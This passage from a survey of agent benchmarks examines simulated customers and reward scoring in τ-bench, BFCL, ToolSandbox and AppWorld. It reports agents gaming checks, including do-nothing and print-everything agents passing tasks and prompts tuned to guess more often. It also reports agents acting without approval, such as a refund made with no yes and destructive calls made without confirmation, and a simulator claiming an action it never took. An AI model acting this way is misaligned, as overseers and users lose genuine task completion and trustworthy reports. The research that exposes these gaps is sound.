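The reward is a poor measure of whether the simulated customer behaved correctly. The customer committed a violation in 24.4% of conversations with a reward of 1. In telecom, the agent had the same success rate, 94.7%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini as the customer, but their fidelity scores were 0.474 and 0.737, respectively. In one successful telecom conversation, Gemma 26B, playing the customer, wrote that it was turning off airplane mode but didn't call the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode.

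The most common violation, with 480 cases, was giving information before the agent asked for it. One simulated customer opened by stating his name and phone number. Jain and Sandhu compared conversations with and without this violation for the same simulator and domain, and found that the success rate differed by only 4 points on average, in no consistent direction. But in successful conversations with early disclosure, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked slightly fewer questions, so it earned the same reward for less of the work the task was designed to test.

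Customers departed from the goal much less often (134 cases), for instance by accepting an outcome that the scenario rules out. Success was 52 points lower in those cases. Some of that gap may exist because confusing tasks cause both customers and agents to make mistakes, but when a customer asks for the wrong thing, the final database will usually be wrong.

The grading also has weaknesses, since the same model wrote and applied the criteria and one author's check covered only a small sample. A mechanical comparison of telecom tool calls found 54 conversations in which the customer never carried out a required change to the phone. In 23 of them, the customer still passed every criterion. Some of these may not be grading errors, because the customer is supposed to act only when asked and the agent may not have asked. Adding the mechanical check did not change the ranking of the simulators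 in telecom.

### People in place of the simulator

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simulators behave like people. In the study, 451 people in the United States played τ-bench customers, and three different people played each of the 165 airline and retail tasks. They read the task's instruction, chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2 and then rated it in a survey. Thirty-one language models played the same customers with the same agent.

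The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave it a higher success rate, up to 77.8%.

One retail task illustrates the difference in style. The customer, Daiki Johnson, wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and zip code, and the order number if possible, the human participant typed only the name and zip code, and later replied "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full, friendly sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. The person took eight turns, while GPT-4o took three. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Only 15.3% of people's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's.

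Zhou and colleagues combine such comparisons into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour they take the simulator's rate M and the human rate H and compute

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

The similarity is 100 if the rates are equal. For GPT-4o's politeness it is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The index averages four groups of behaviours (style, information, clarification and reactions to errors) with agreement on success rates and agreement on survey ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers.

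Zhou and colleagues describe the simulators as an "easy mode" that inflates success rates, because the simulators give full information, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and rarely get angry. Success rates were clearly higher with the simulators than with the study's participants, but the cause is less certain. The researchers did not change one behaviour at a time, and Jain and Sandhu's results suggest that disclosing information early has little effect on the reward when it is the only change.

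The participants were also acting from written instructions. Someone told to ask for a red suitcase can misread the page, and the agent then fails a task that it might have completed for a real buyer. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 screen out conversations with poor role-playing, but that can't have removed every mistake. On the other hand, real customers often have vaguer wishes than the instructions give. The success rate with a shop's actual customers could therefore be higher or lower than 63.6%.

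The simulators also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 scored it higher for human-likeness than people did, by 55% of the rating scale. People often disagreed with the reward too, judging 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful. The participants could not check the final database against the correct one, so their judgments measure customer satisfaction rather than correct action by the agent.

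### Differences by task and by group of customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined which tasks and customers a simulator represents badly. They first tested GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, changing only the simulator. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

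Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most combinations of age and dialect or country. Each person played the customer in four of 18 retail tasks. To choose the 18, the researchers had run GPT-4o as both agent and customer five times on every retail task, then taken three tasks at each level of success, from zero to five successful runs.

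With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, not far from the 50% in simulation. That small difference conceals larger errors in opposite directions. On the tasks that never succeeded in simulation, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it managed only 39.0%. To keep such errors from cancelling out, Seshadri and colleagues calculate an expected calibration error:

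ECE = Σ w_i × |h_i − s_i|,

where h_i and s_i are the success rates with people and with the simulator at difficulty level i, and w_i is the share of human conversations at that level. For the American participants, the average gap was 15.1 percentage points.

Simulation therefore seems to underestimate success on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderate ones. Some of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because the difficulty levels come from the same five simulated runs that are compared with people. If an agent completes a task 20% of the time, it has about a one in three chance of failing all five runs (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The task would then count as impossible, and any new set of conversations, simulated or human, would probably have a higher success rate. Repeating the simulation on the same 18 tasks would show how much of the gap remains without this artefact.

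The differences between groups don't depend on how the tasks were sorted in this way, since every group drew from the same 18 tasks.

| Group | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
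| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point gap between the two American dialect groups persisted after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. Still, a company that relied on the simulated success rate of 50% would have overestimated the agent's success with African American Vernacular English speakers by about 11 points, though the estimate would have been almost exactly right for the Standard American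 English speakers.

Conversations with simulators and with people also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones, where the customer was usually at fault. A developer who studied only simulated failures would see many errors in the agent's actions and few of the misunderstandings that arise with people.

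| How the simulator goes wrong or differs from people | Effect on the measured success rate |
|---|---|
| Ends the conversation before the agent can act | Usually lowers it |
| Forgets a condition or accepts the wrong outcome | Lowers it, often decisively |
| Gives details before the agent asks | Changes it little, but the agent does less work |
| Is more cooperative and polite than people | Probably raises it |
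| Never abandons its goal | Probably raises it, but by an unknown amount |
| Uses one style for all customers | Overstates it for the groups the agent serves worst |

These effects go in both directions, so a simulator can produce a realistic average for the wrong reasons, and a lower success rate is not by itself evidence that the simulated customer is more realistic. In Zhou and colleagues' study, four small models specially trained to imitate people produced lower success rates than human users did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

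### Making simulators more realistic

Prompting simulated users to behave more realistically has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did and showed no more emotion than before. On the 50 tasks tested, its User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

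When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to limit its polite phrases, simulated results moved closer to those of African American Vernacular English speakers and further from those of Standard American English speakers. Giving the simulator an Indian name and location cut the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya raised it by 8.6 points.

Other researchers train models specifically to play users. General-purpose models have learned to be helpful and explicit, which many customers are not. To build *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained two small open models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, in three stages:

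- The models learned to predict the human's next message in 21.2 million examples from conversations between people and AI assistants.
- They then trained on 2,155 conversations in which users had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. This taught the models to write a private thought before each message.
- Finally, they practised on a range of simulation tasks, with a reward for realistic conduct. One task used customer-support scenarios and 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as adding requirements late, judging an answer by an unstated standard or insisting on something the agent has already explained is impossible.

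On τ-bench, the larger model had a calibration error of 6.9 points when simulating the customer, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5. Phan and colleagues also trained agents with the larger model as the user. These agents averaged 29.5 across eight test environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They also did better with all nine simulators they had not trained with.

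The calibration result calls for caution. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with people 63.6% of the time, exactly the rate Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused the older figure, ordinary simulators may appear to inflate success partly because GPT-5.5 is a better agent than GPT-5.2.

A later comparison, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), was much less favourable to MIMESIS. It tested six simulators against 351 real sessions, and the larger MIMESIS model came last with 51 out of 100. The GPT-4.1 customer from τ²-bench scored 59, and a simulator introduced in the paper scored highest with 70. MIMESIS matched the τ²-bench customer on behaviour across the whole population but was worse at reproducing individual conversations. So far, special training has improved simulators on some measures of realism but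 has not made them a dependable general substitute for people.

*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) has a language model try to tell human conversations from simulated ones. This test can detect an unnatural style, but a simulator could pass it and still omit half of Ivan's conditions.

### Why evaluators still use simulators

Simulated customers are cheap and available at any hour. In τ²-bench, simulating the customer with GPT-4.1 cost about 6 cents per conversation. The human participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study needed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, or roughly ten minutes of paid time per conversation. A developer who changes a prompt every day can't recruit several hundred people each time, and would get different people if they did. A simulator can present the same customers to every version of the agent.

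For many decisions, the developer only needs to know which agent is better. A simulator that inflates every agent's score equally would still rank them correctly. Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues each tested people with only one agent, so neither study can show whether simulators rank agents correctly. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* offers some evidence by comparing simulators' rankings of nine agents with a reference based on real users' satisfaction. The simulator that ranked the agents best had a Kendall correlation (a measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.67, which corresponds to ordering about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly. The simulator with the best overall score had a correlation of only 0.44, or about 26 pairs. Simulators are therefore informative for broad comparisons, but they can put closely matched agents in the wrong order.

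### Choosing and checking a simulator

A more expensive model doesn't necessarily simulate the user more faithfully. Jain and Sandhu found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost ten times as much as Gemma 31B and followed its instructions less often. They recommend setting a minimum fidelity score and using the cheapest model that reaches it. Evaluators should measure fidelity on their own tasks, because it can vary widely between domains. Qwen3.6 35B, for example, scored 0.866 in banking and 0.254 in telecom.

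Every agent in a comparison should be tested with the same simulator, including the same version and prompt. Changing the simulator moved GPT-4o's retail score by 9 points, enough to reverse the order of two similar agents. Companies also withdraw old models. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper, but it had been retired. King and Flanigan avoid this problem by releasing an open-weight simulator, whose files anyone can keep, with their benchmark. Repeating part of the evaluation with a second simulator helps check whether the conclusion depends on the first.

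Someone also has to read a sample of the conversations, and detecting rarer errors requires a larger sample. If 6% of conversations contain a critical error, someone who reads 20 has about a 29% chance of seeing none (0.94²⁰), and someone who reads 50 has less than a 5% chance. If a reader finds no critical errors in n randomly chosen conversations, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above roughly 6% therefore takes 50 conversations without a critical error, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 300. The sample should include both successes and failures, since many of the violations that Jain and Sandhu found were in conversations with a reward of 1.

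Claims about people, such as that an agent is ready for a shop's customers or serves different groups equally well, need tests with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. People should test at least two of the agents, because testing only one cannot show whether the ranking from simulation holds. The participants should resemble the actual customers in age, dialect and familiarity with the technology, and bring their own requests where possible.

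## Scoring a conversation: how the reward is computed

When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program turns what happened into a reward. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues compute it as the product of two factors:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor, r_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to the annotated one and 0 otherwise. The second, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain every fact the task requires. Some tasks require no facts, so their reward depends only on the database.

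### Four endings for one return

Mei Davis can either return her water bottle or exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but the only correct outcome is the return. The annotation for her task lists one state-changing action, returning the bottle with a refund to her credit card. It also lists two strings, "54.04" and "41.64", the dollar amounts she would save with the return and with the exchange.

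| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her both amounts, gets a yes and returns the bottle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gets a yes and returns the bottle, but mentions only the $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does everything in the first row, then also exchanges an item from another order | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tells her both amounts and returns the bottle without waiting for a yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

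The extra exchange has to be on another order (assuming she has one), because the tool would reject an exchange on the order with the returned bottle. The rejected call would leave the database unchanged, so the reward would still be 1.

In the last row, the agent broke the shop's rule about approval, but the database has no field that would show it. Yao and colleagues give this example to explain why a reward of 1 may be "necessary but not sufficient" for success.

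A reward of 1 is not strictly necessary for a good conversation. The program computes r_output by searching for the exact characters, so an agent that told Mei she would save "about $54" would get a reward of 0, though she would probably be satisfied. The check can also be too lenient. An agent could swap the two amounts, or give them only after making the return, and r_output would still be 1. It would also be 1 if the agent wrote "$154.04", which contains the string "54.04". The annotation can also be wrong (see the next section).

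The final database has to match the correct one, but the agent can reach it through many sequences of calls. It can look up records in any order, make calls that fail, and try again. Lu and colleagues overstate the requirement when they write that τ-bench requires the agent's actions to match a single predetermined sequence.

Yao and colleagues defend the reward as fast to compute and free of subjective human judgment, though it requires slow, careful annotation. They also argued in 2024 that it was already hard enough for the models of the time. That argument is much weaker now that the best models no longer differ much on the successor benchmark.

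### Five criteria in τ²-bench

Barres and colleagues keep both of these checks and add three more. Each task specifies which of the five apply to it.

| Criterion | What has to be true | What can wrongly pass | What can wrongly fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database check | The final database equals the annotated one | A correct change that the customer never approved | A different outcome that is just as good |
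| Status assertions | Certain conditions hold at the end, such as working phone service | Harmful changes that no assertion covers | Few good outcomes, if the conditions are well chosen |
| Communication check | The agent's messages contain the required information | The right figure in a false sentence | The right fact in other words |
| Natural-language assertions | A described event took place, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue" | Whatever the judge overlooks | Whatever the judge misreads |
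| Action matching | Every call in the annotated solution appears in the trajectory | The right calls followed by others that undo them | A different route to the same result |

In telecom, Barres and colleagues use only the status assertions, except that tasks meant to end with a transfer to a human also require the transfer. Assertions suit telecom because an agent can reasonably take the steps to investigate a broken phone in many different orders.

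The criteria can give different results for the same conversation. John Smith's phone is in airplane mode and has a loose SIM card. Suppose he turns airplane mode off, reseats the card and then turns airplane mode on again by mistake. Action matching would pass because both solution calls are in the trajectory, but the assertion would fail because his phone has no service.

Only the natural-language assertions could easily cover Mei's missing approval. A task writer could add the condition that the agent got her consent before making the return, and the last ending in her table would then earn 0. But a program can't check this condition by comparing records, so it needs an LLM judge, a language model that reads the conversation and grades it, and such judges make mistakes.

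The same choice arises in *OpenApps* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate apps through the screen. It rejects rewards for imitating a demonstration, because many sequences of actions can lead to the same goal. It also rejects checks for one specific change, because an agent could buy the right flight and also send the customer's credit card details to a third party. It instead compares the complete state of the apps with a target state. This is essentially τ-bench's database check, and it again allows only one correct outcome.

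### Checking after every turn

τ-bench checks the database only at the end of a conversation because nobody can say in advance what it should contain halfway through. One simulated customer may ask for the return first and another for the exchange. The multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) uses fixed user messages, so Patil and colleagues could specify the correct calls for each turn.

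Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the checker's code. It works like this:

1. The program creates two identical copies of the simulated services, such as a file system or a trading account.
2. For each user message, it runs the model's calls on one copy and the reference calls on the other.
3. It compares the visible state of the two copies. It also checks that every result returned by the reference calls is among the results the model has obtained so far.
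4. If the reference makes a call on that turn and the model makes none, the turn fails.
5. The conversation passes only if every turn passes.

The second check in step 3 resembles r_output, but it doesn't cover what the model tells the user. When a user asks for an account balance, a BFCL model can pass this check by calling the function that returns the balance, even if it then tells the user the wrong number. In τ-bench, the agent's messages to the user have to contain the right number.

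Checking each turn shows where an error occurred, which a single comparison at the end cannot do, but it also gives the model less room to repair mistakes. A model can recover from a failed call within a turn. *Switchcraft* (2026) found at least one failed call in 12–45% of correct turns, depending on the model. But if the state is still wrong when the turn ends, the conversation fails, even if the model would have corrected it one message later.

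Unnecessary calls, such as making the same lookup four times or deleting a file and creating it again, don't lower the score as long as the visible state is correct and the required results are present. The file system's current directory is not part of the visible state, so moving to the wrong directory affects the score only if a later call depends on it.

Kovalenko and Redchych rescored the conversations of 11 open models with stricter rules. Under one rule, a conversation fails if the model makes a destructive call that is not in the reference. The ranking hardly changed, but the leading model lost 14.5 points. Some of the extra destructive calls may have been harmless. For example, if the reference moves a file with a single call, a model that copies the file and deletes the original reaches the same state with one extra deletion.

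### When asking first loses the point

Asking for approval earns an agent no extra reward in τ-bench and can lower its score in BFCL. BFCL's user messages are fixed, so nobody answers the question. If the model only asks, it makes no function call in that turn, and the turn fails if the reference includes one.

Kovalenko and Redchych found that 322 of the 734 reference turns in the basic category contain a destructive call with no confirmation beforehand. Their definition is broad, since a function counts as destructive if at least one of four annotators judged it so. It includes pressing a car's brake pedal, but also deleting files, sending messages and placing orders, where many users would want the model to check first.

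Two of the four categories are supposed to test whether a model asks when it should. Each conversation in them withholds a function or a piece of information for one turn. For example, the user wants to buy shares but doesn't say in which company. The right response is to ask, so the reference for that turn contains no calls. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the checker skips any turn with an empty reference. A model therefore gets no credit for asking and loses nothing on that turn for guessing, although a wrong purchase may cause a failure later. The benchmark's developers once added a check for these turns but removed it eight days later.

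Liu and Han built a measure of the missing decision. Each of these conversations has a twin in which the same request is complete, so they could compare what a model does with and without the information:

decision accuracy = ½ × [P(acts | information present) + P(holds back | information missing)]

"Acts" means the model attempts a call that would change something. A model that always acts or never acts has a decision accuracy of 50%. GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones, so its decision accuracy was 80.7%, the highest of seven models. But its official score on the same incomplete conversations was only 32.7%, the second lowest.

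The difference in ranking does not prove that the scoring is faulty, because the official score also covers all the other turns, and several of the seven models had similar decision accuracy. A second experiment is more convincing because the model stays the same. Liu and Han added one line to GPT-5.4's prompt telling it to act directly without asking. Its decision accuracy barely changed (up 1.1 points, 95% interval −2.5 to +4.8), but its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category. In the category with missing information, the share of incomplete requests on which it attempted a change rose from 11.4% to 22.8%, so a developer who tuned the prompt to the official score would have produced an agent that guesses twice as often.

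For most models, the loss from unanswered questions is probably much smaller. When Kovalenko and Redchych gave the benchmark a simple scripted user that answers proposals, models that asked questions gained up to four points and the others gained nothing. The gains came from questions about missing details, not from requests for permission. Across 712 conversations that need a destructive call, no model completed more than six with every such call confirmed. BFCL's function descriptions don't mark which calls delete, send or pay, and unlike τ-bench's retail policy, they don't require the model to ask for confirmation.

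### Required and forbidden events

In ToolSandbox, Lu and colleagues score the events along the way as well as the end. A person writes a list of *milestones*, events that must happen, and sometimes *minefields*, events that must not. In one task the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. The milestones are:

1. Cellular service is on.
2. The agent has searched the contacts with the correct arguments.
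3. After both of these, the agent has called the message tool with the correct arguments.
4. The message database then contains a message to exactly the right number, with roughly the right text.

The first two can come in either order. The program tries every permissible way of matching milestones to points in the conversation, gives each match a similarity between 0 and 1, and keeps the best average. The minefields then act as a veto:

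score = score_M+ × I(score_M− = 0)

Here score_M+ is the average similarity to the milestones and score_M− is the same quantity for the minefields. The function I is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so any match with a minefield reduces the whole score to 0.

Suppose the agent turns on the service and finds the contact but never sends the message. It has matched two of the four milestones and scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. The program scores the fourth milestone by taking the geometric mean of two similarities, one for the number and one for the text. A message to the right number whose text has a similarity of 0.81 would get √(1 × 0.81) = 0.9. The same text sent to the wrong number would get √(0 × 0.81) = 0, so the number has to be right but the wording can vary.

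Minefields mostly appear in tasks that the agent can't complete. In one, the user asks a question that requires today's date, but no tool supplies it. GPT-4 made up a date and passed it to the tool that calculates the time between two dates. That call was a minefield, so the score was 0.

The method still checks only what somebody thought to write down. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that writing milestones takes many iterations and detailed knowledge of the tools, which makes it hard to add tasks. They also say that ToolSandbox doesn't address mandatory confirmation or authentication. Milestones can have a required order, so the user's approval could in principle be a milestone that must come before a purchase, but a program would need to recognise the request for approval and the user's answer in free text.

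### Checking that nothing else changed

AppWorld, a benchmark from 2024, has nine simulated everyday apps, including ones for shopping, payments and music. A program compares the databases before and after each task and runs tests written for that task. According to *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), the tests verify that all the expected changes took place and no unexpected ones did, while allowing for several valid solutions. The agent has to pass every test.

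This seems to combine the strengths of τ²-bench's assertions and τ-bench's database check, but a test for "no unexpected changes" is hard to write. In one AppWorld task, the user paid for a work dinner and wants payment requests sent to the three coworkers who still owe a share. The tests check which tables changed, that the agent didn't edit or delete existing requests, and that each coworker's new request is for the right amount. They don't count the new requests, so an agent that asks one coworker for the money twice still passes.

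Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, discovered this by planting errors in correct solutions. Abrich took 48 tasks, built from 16 templates with three variants each, and ran two kinds of altered solution:

- In 168 runs, some of the requested work was missing or wrong. The tests rejected all of them.
- In 48 runs, the solution repeated its last state-changing call. For 11 templates the repetition added nothing to the database. For the other five it created an extra record, and the tests missed it in two.

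These numbers don't estimate how often real agents pass by mistake, since Abrich designed the errors after reading the tests. But repeating a call is a natural mistake for an agent that can't tell whether its first attempt worked, and 29 failed attempts in AppWorld's published runs contain the same payment request twice. Adding one line per template to require the right number of new records rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the correct solutions. This change would not catch every side effect. One of the earlier agent runs that Abrich regraded had also started playing music that nobody asked for, and it passed both the old tests and the new ones.

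τ-bench's comparison would have caught the duplicate request without anybody having to think of it, because a database with four requests is not identical to one with three. The cost is that τ-bench can include only tasks with a single correct outcome. AppWorld's builders can include tasks with several, but then they have to anticipate each kind of damage separately.

The choice also matters when developers use the reward for training. An agent can't learn to avoid the duplicate from a reward that is the same with or without it. Abrich names three training methods that take their rewards from these AppWorld tests.

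Chen and colleagues also included questions to the user in the score. They took AppWorld tasks and removed a detail, made the goal impossible or added a reason to ask for approval. For example, the user's brother has sent money for some shopping, but the amount doesn't match the price of the items he listed. Each task comes with a list of questions the agent should ask and the answers to them. When the agent writes to the simulated user, the language model playing the user first decides which of the listed questions, if any, the agent has asked. The program then adds one more test, which the agent passes only if it asked every listed question. Extra questions carry no penalty, because some may be reasonable.

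The added test is closer to what Mei's shop requires than anything in τ-bench's reward. It works because the builders know exactly what they removed, but it depends on the simulator recognising the agent's questions correctly. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the test checks whether the agent asked but not when, so an agent that acted first and asked afterwards might still pass if the outcome was right.

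### One request or the whole conversation

All of these programs also need a rule for what counts as one success. A customer may make several requests in one conversation, and an agent that handles most requests correctly can still leave most customers with at least one request unresolved.

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) reports success per request and per conversation. Each of its 2,620 problems begins with a vague request, such as asking when the "big game" is, and the simulated user then makes two more requests that build on the agent's answers. An LLM judge decides, without an annotated database, whether the agent fully met the user's need on each request. The judge agreed substantially but not perfectly with human graders. The best of nine agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 69.6% of the requests but completed all three in only 39.8% of the conversations.

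A gap of this kind is unavoidable unless an agent's failures all fall in the same conversations. If the outcomes were independent, so that success on one request said nothing about success on the others, the chance of completing all three would be

0.696 × 0.696 × 0.696 ≈ 0.34.

This calculation also assumes the same success rate for every request, but the agent succeeded on 74.7% of the first requests, 65.4% of the second and 68.6% of the third. Multiplying those three rates still gives nearly the same answer, 33.5%. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, the agent would complete all three requests in 65.4% of conversations, the success rate for the second request alone. The actual rate of 39.8% is about a fifth of the way from the 33.5% expected if failures were independent to the 65.4% maximum.

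So successes do cluster, but only moderately. Gholami and colleagues suggest two reasons. Some problems may be harder than others, or an agent that finds the right tool early may go on to do well with it. We can't tell from the totals which explanation is right. Differences in difficulty alone could produce the result. If half the problems allowed an 87% success rate on each request and the other half 52%, and outcomes within each problem were independent, the agent would succeed on about 70% of requests and complete 40% of conversations.

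Task outcomes cluster more strongly in AppWorld-UL. Chen and colleagues group the tasks into scenarios, each containing three variants of one task with different details, and report how often an agent completes all three. When the goal was impossible, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 completed 61.8% of the tasks and 44.1% of the scenarios. If the outcomes were independent, we would expect it to complete about 24% of the scenarios. There are only 34 such scenarios, but it makes sense that variants of one task succeed or fail together more often than three different requests do.

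The two ToolTurns measures rank the nine agents almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 would be perfect agreement), so someone choosing between agents would reach much the same decision with either. The difference between 70% and 40% is large for someone deciding whether an agent is good enough to use, and the right figure depends on what the customers need. The rate per request is informative if customers tend to make unrelated requests and can easily get help with one that fails. Customers changing a flight and the hotel that goes with it need both changes to succeed, so the rate per conversation is more useful in their case.

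### Partial credit

One form of partial credit is the fraction of requests completed, so an agent that completes two of three scores 2/3 for the conversation. Another is ToolSandbox's average over milestones. τ-bench, BFCL and AppWorld give no partial credit.

A score of 0 doesn't show how much of a task the agent completed. In one ToolSandbox conversation, GPT-4o used up its turns on a series of phone settings and never finished the task. The milestones it reached show that it could work out the settings and find the phone's location, so Lu and colleagues conclude that it needed to become more efficient at that stage. An all-or-nothing reward would give this conversation the same score as one in which the agent did nothing useful. Partial credit also helps to distinguish between agents on tasks that none of them can complete.

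But partial credit requires someone to decide how much each part is worth. If τ-bench took the average of its two factors instead of the product, Mei's second and third endings would both score 0.5. In one the agent forgot to mention a figure, and in the other it exchanged something she never asked to exchange. Most shops would consider the unwanted exchange much worse.

The parts of a task may also depend on each other. When the agent exchanged only Yusuf Rossi's keyboard, it could no longer exchange his thermostat. Scoring each request separately would give the agent half credit, even though the first exchange prevented the second.

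An average is also harder to interpret. A mean of 0.7 could come from 70% of customers getting everything they wanted or from every customer getting 70% of it. For this reason, some researchers restore a pass mark. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) follows earlier work in counting a ToolSandbox task as a success if its score is above 0.55. On a task with four milestones, an agent can fail any one of them completely and still pass with 0.75.

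Grades for conversation quality are even less closely related to task completion. Gholami and colleagues also had their judge grade each conversation for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest weighted average grade of the nine agents but the second-lowest success rate, 56.3%. It made few calls and kept its statements consistent with the results, so it received high grades whether or not the user got an answer. Across the nine agents, the rank correlation between quality grades and success rates was only 0.23.

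For customer service, an all-or-nothing reward is the safer main score, because a wrong refund is unacceptable even if the agent gets everything else right. For developers who want to measure progress, ToolSandbox's veto is a compromise that gives partial credit for completed steps but no credit at all if the agent takes a forbidden action. Evaluators who keep the 0-or-1 reward can still save each of its factors separately without extra work. If most of an agent's failures have r_action = 1 and r_output = 0, it is changing the records correctly but leaving out information, which a developer may be able to fix by adding a line to the prompt.

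## Checking the benchmark for wrong answers and shortcuts

A reward program compares each conversation with an *answer key*, the outcome that the task's author marked as correct. The program fails agents that did everything right if the key is wrong, and passes agents that did nothing useful if the key is too easy to match. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for finding such faults and applies it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven of the ten had some tasks that were impossible or had shortcuts, and seven of the ten had scoring that could give the wrong verdict.

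An auditor can start by searching existing results for tasks that no agent solves, and then run a few trivial agents to see which tasks they pass. Comparing every answer key with the policy takes much longer, and so does looking for valid solutions that the keys reject. Finally, the auditor has to check whether the agent could have seen the test tasks beforehand.

### Tasks that no agent solves

Princeton's leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* lists 26 results and has a heatmap of how often each agent solved each task. If every agent had an independent 10% chance of solving a hard but sound task, the probability that all 26 would fail is 0.9²⁶, or about 6%. The real probability is higher because agents tend to fail at the same things, but the heatmap is still a quick way to find tasks that no agent solved, which reviewers can read first.

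Some faults leave a task solvable only some of the time. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 165 τ-bench tasks by hand and judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, one customer is supposed to pay with "the credit card" but has two cards on file, and the answer key accepts only one. If the simulated customer picks a card at random, a flawless agent will succeed half the time. The auditor should therefore also read tasks on which a strong agent's results vary from trial to trial.

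### Agents that do nothing

Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that stops without doing anything. It earned a reward on 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks (7 of 115). A GPT-4o agent had scored about 35% on the airline tasks.

In these tasks the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. The program checks nothing else, because the tasks don't require the agent to state any particular facts. An agent that never reads the customer's message and changes nothing therefore passes.

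A second trivial agent printed all the data it could find. It scored 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail, passing one more airline task and four more retail tasks than the first. These extra tasks require only a short piece of text, such as "4", which an agent that prints everything is bound to include.

Zhu and colleagues describe the 38% as an overestimate of performance, which is too strong, because an agent that looks up the ticket, applies the rule and refuses has earned its reward. Agents also don't always refuse when they should. GPT-4o scored below 38%, so it must have failed some of these tasks, and an agent can only fail them by making a change.

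The overall score mixes two abilities. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30 of the 50 airline tasks. It could have passed all 19 tasks that need no change and only 11 of the other 31 (35%), or 10 of the 19 and 20 of the 31 (65%). Reporting the two groups separately would let an airline see which of these agents it was getting, without running any new conversations.

### Rewards for ending at the right moment

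An agent can also get full reward by accident on tasks where the database should not change. Simulated customers sometimes approve a change and end the conversation in the same message. If the agent has agreed to a forbidden refund, it then has no chance to issue it, so the database stays correct and the reward is 1.

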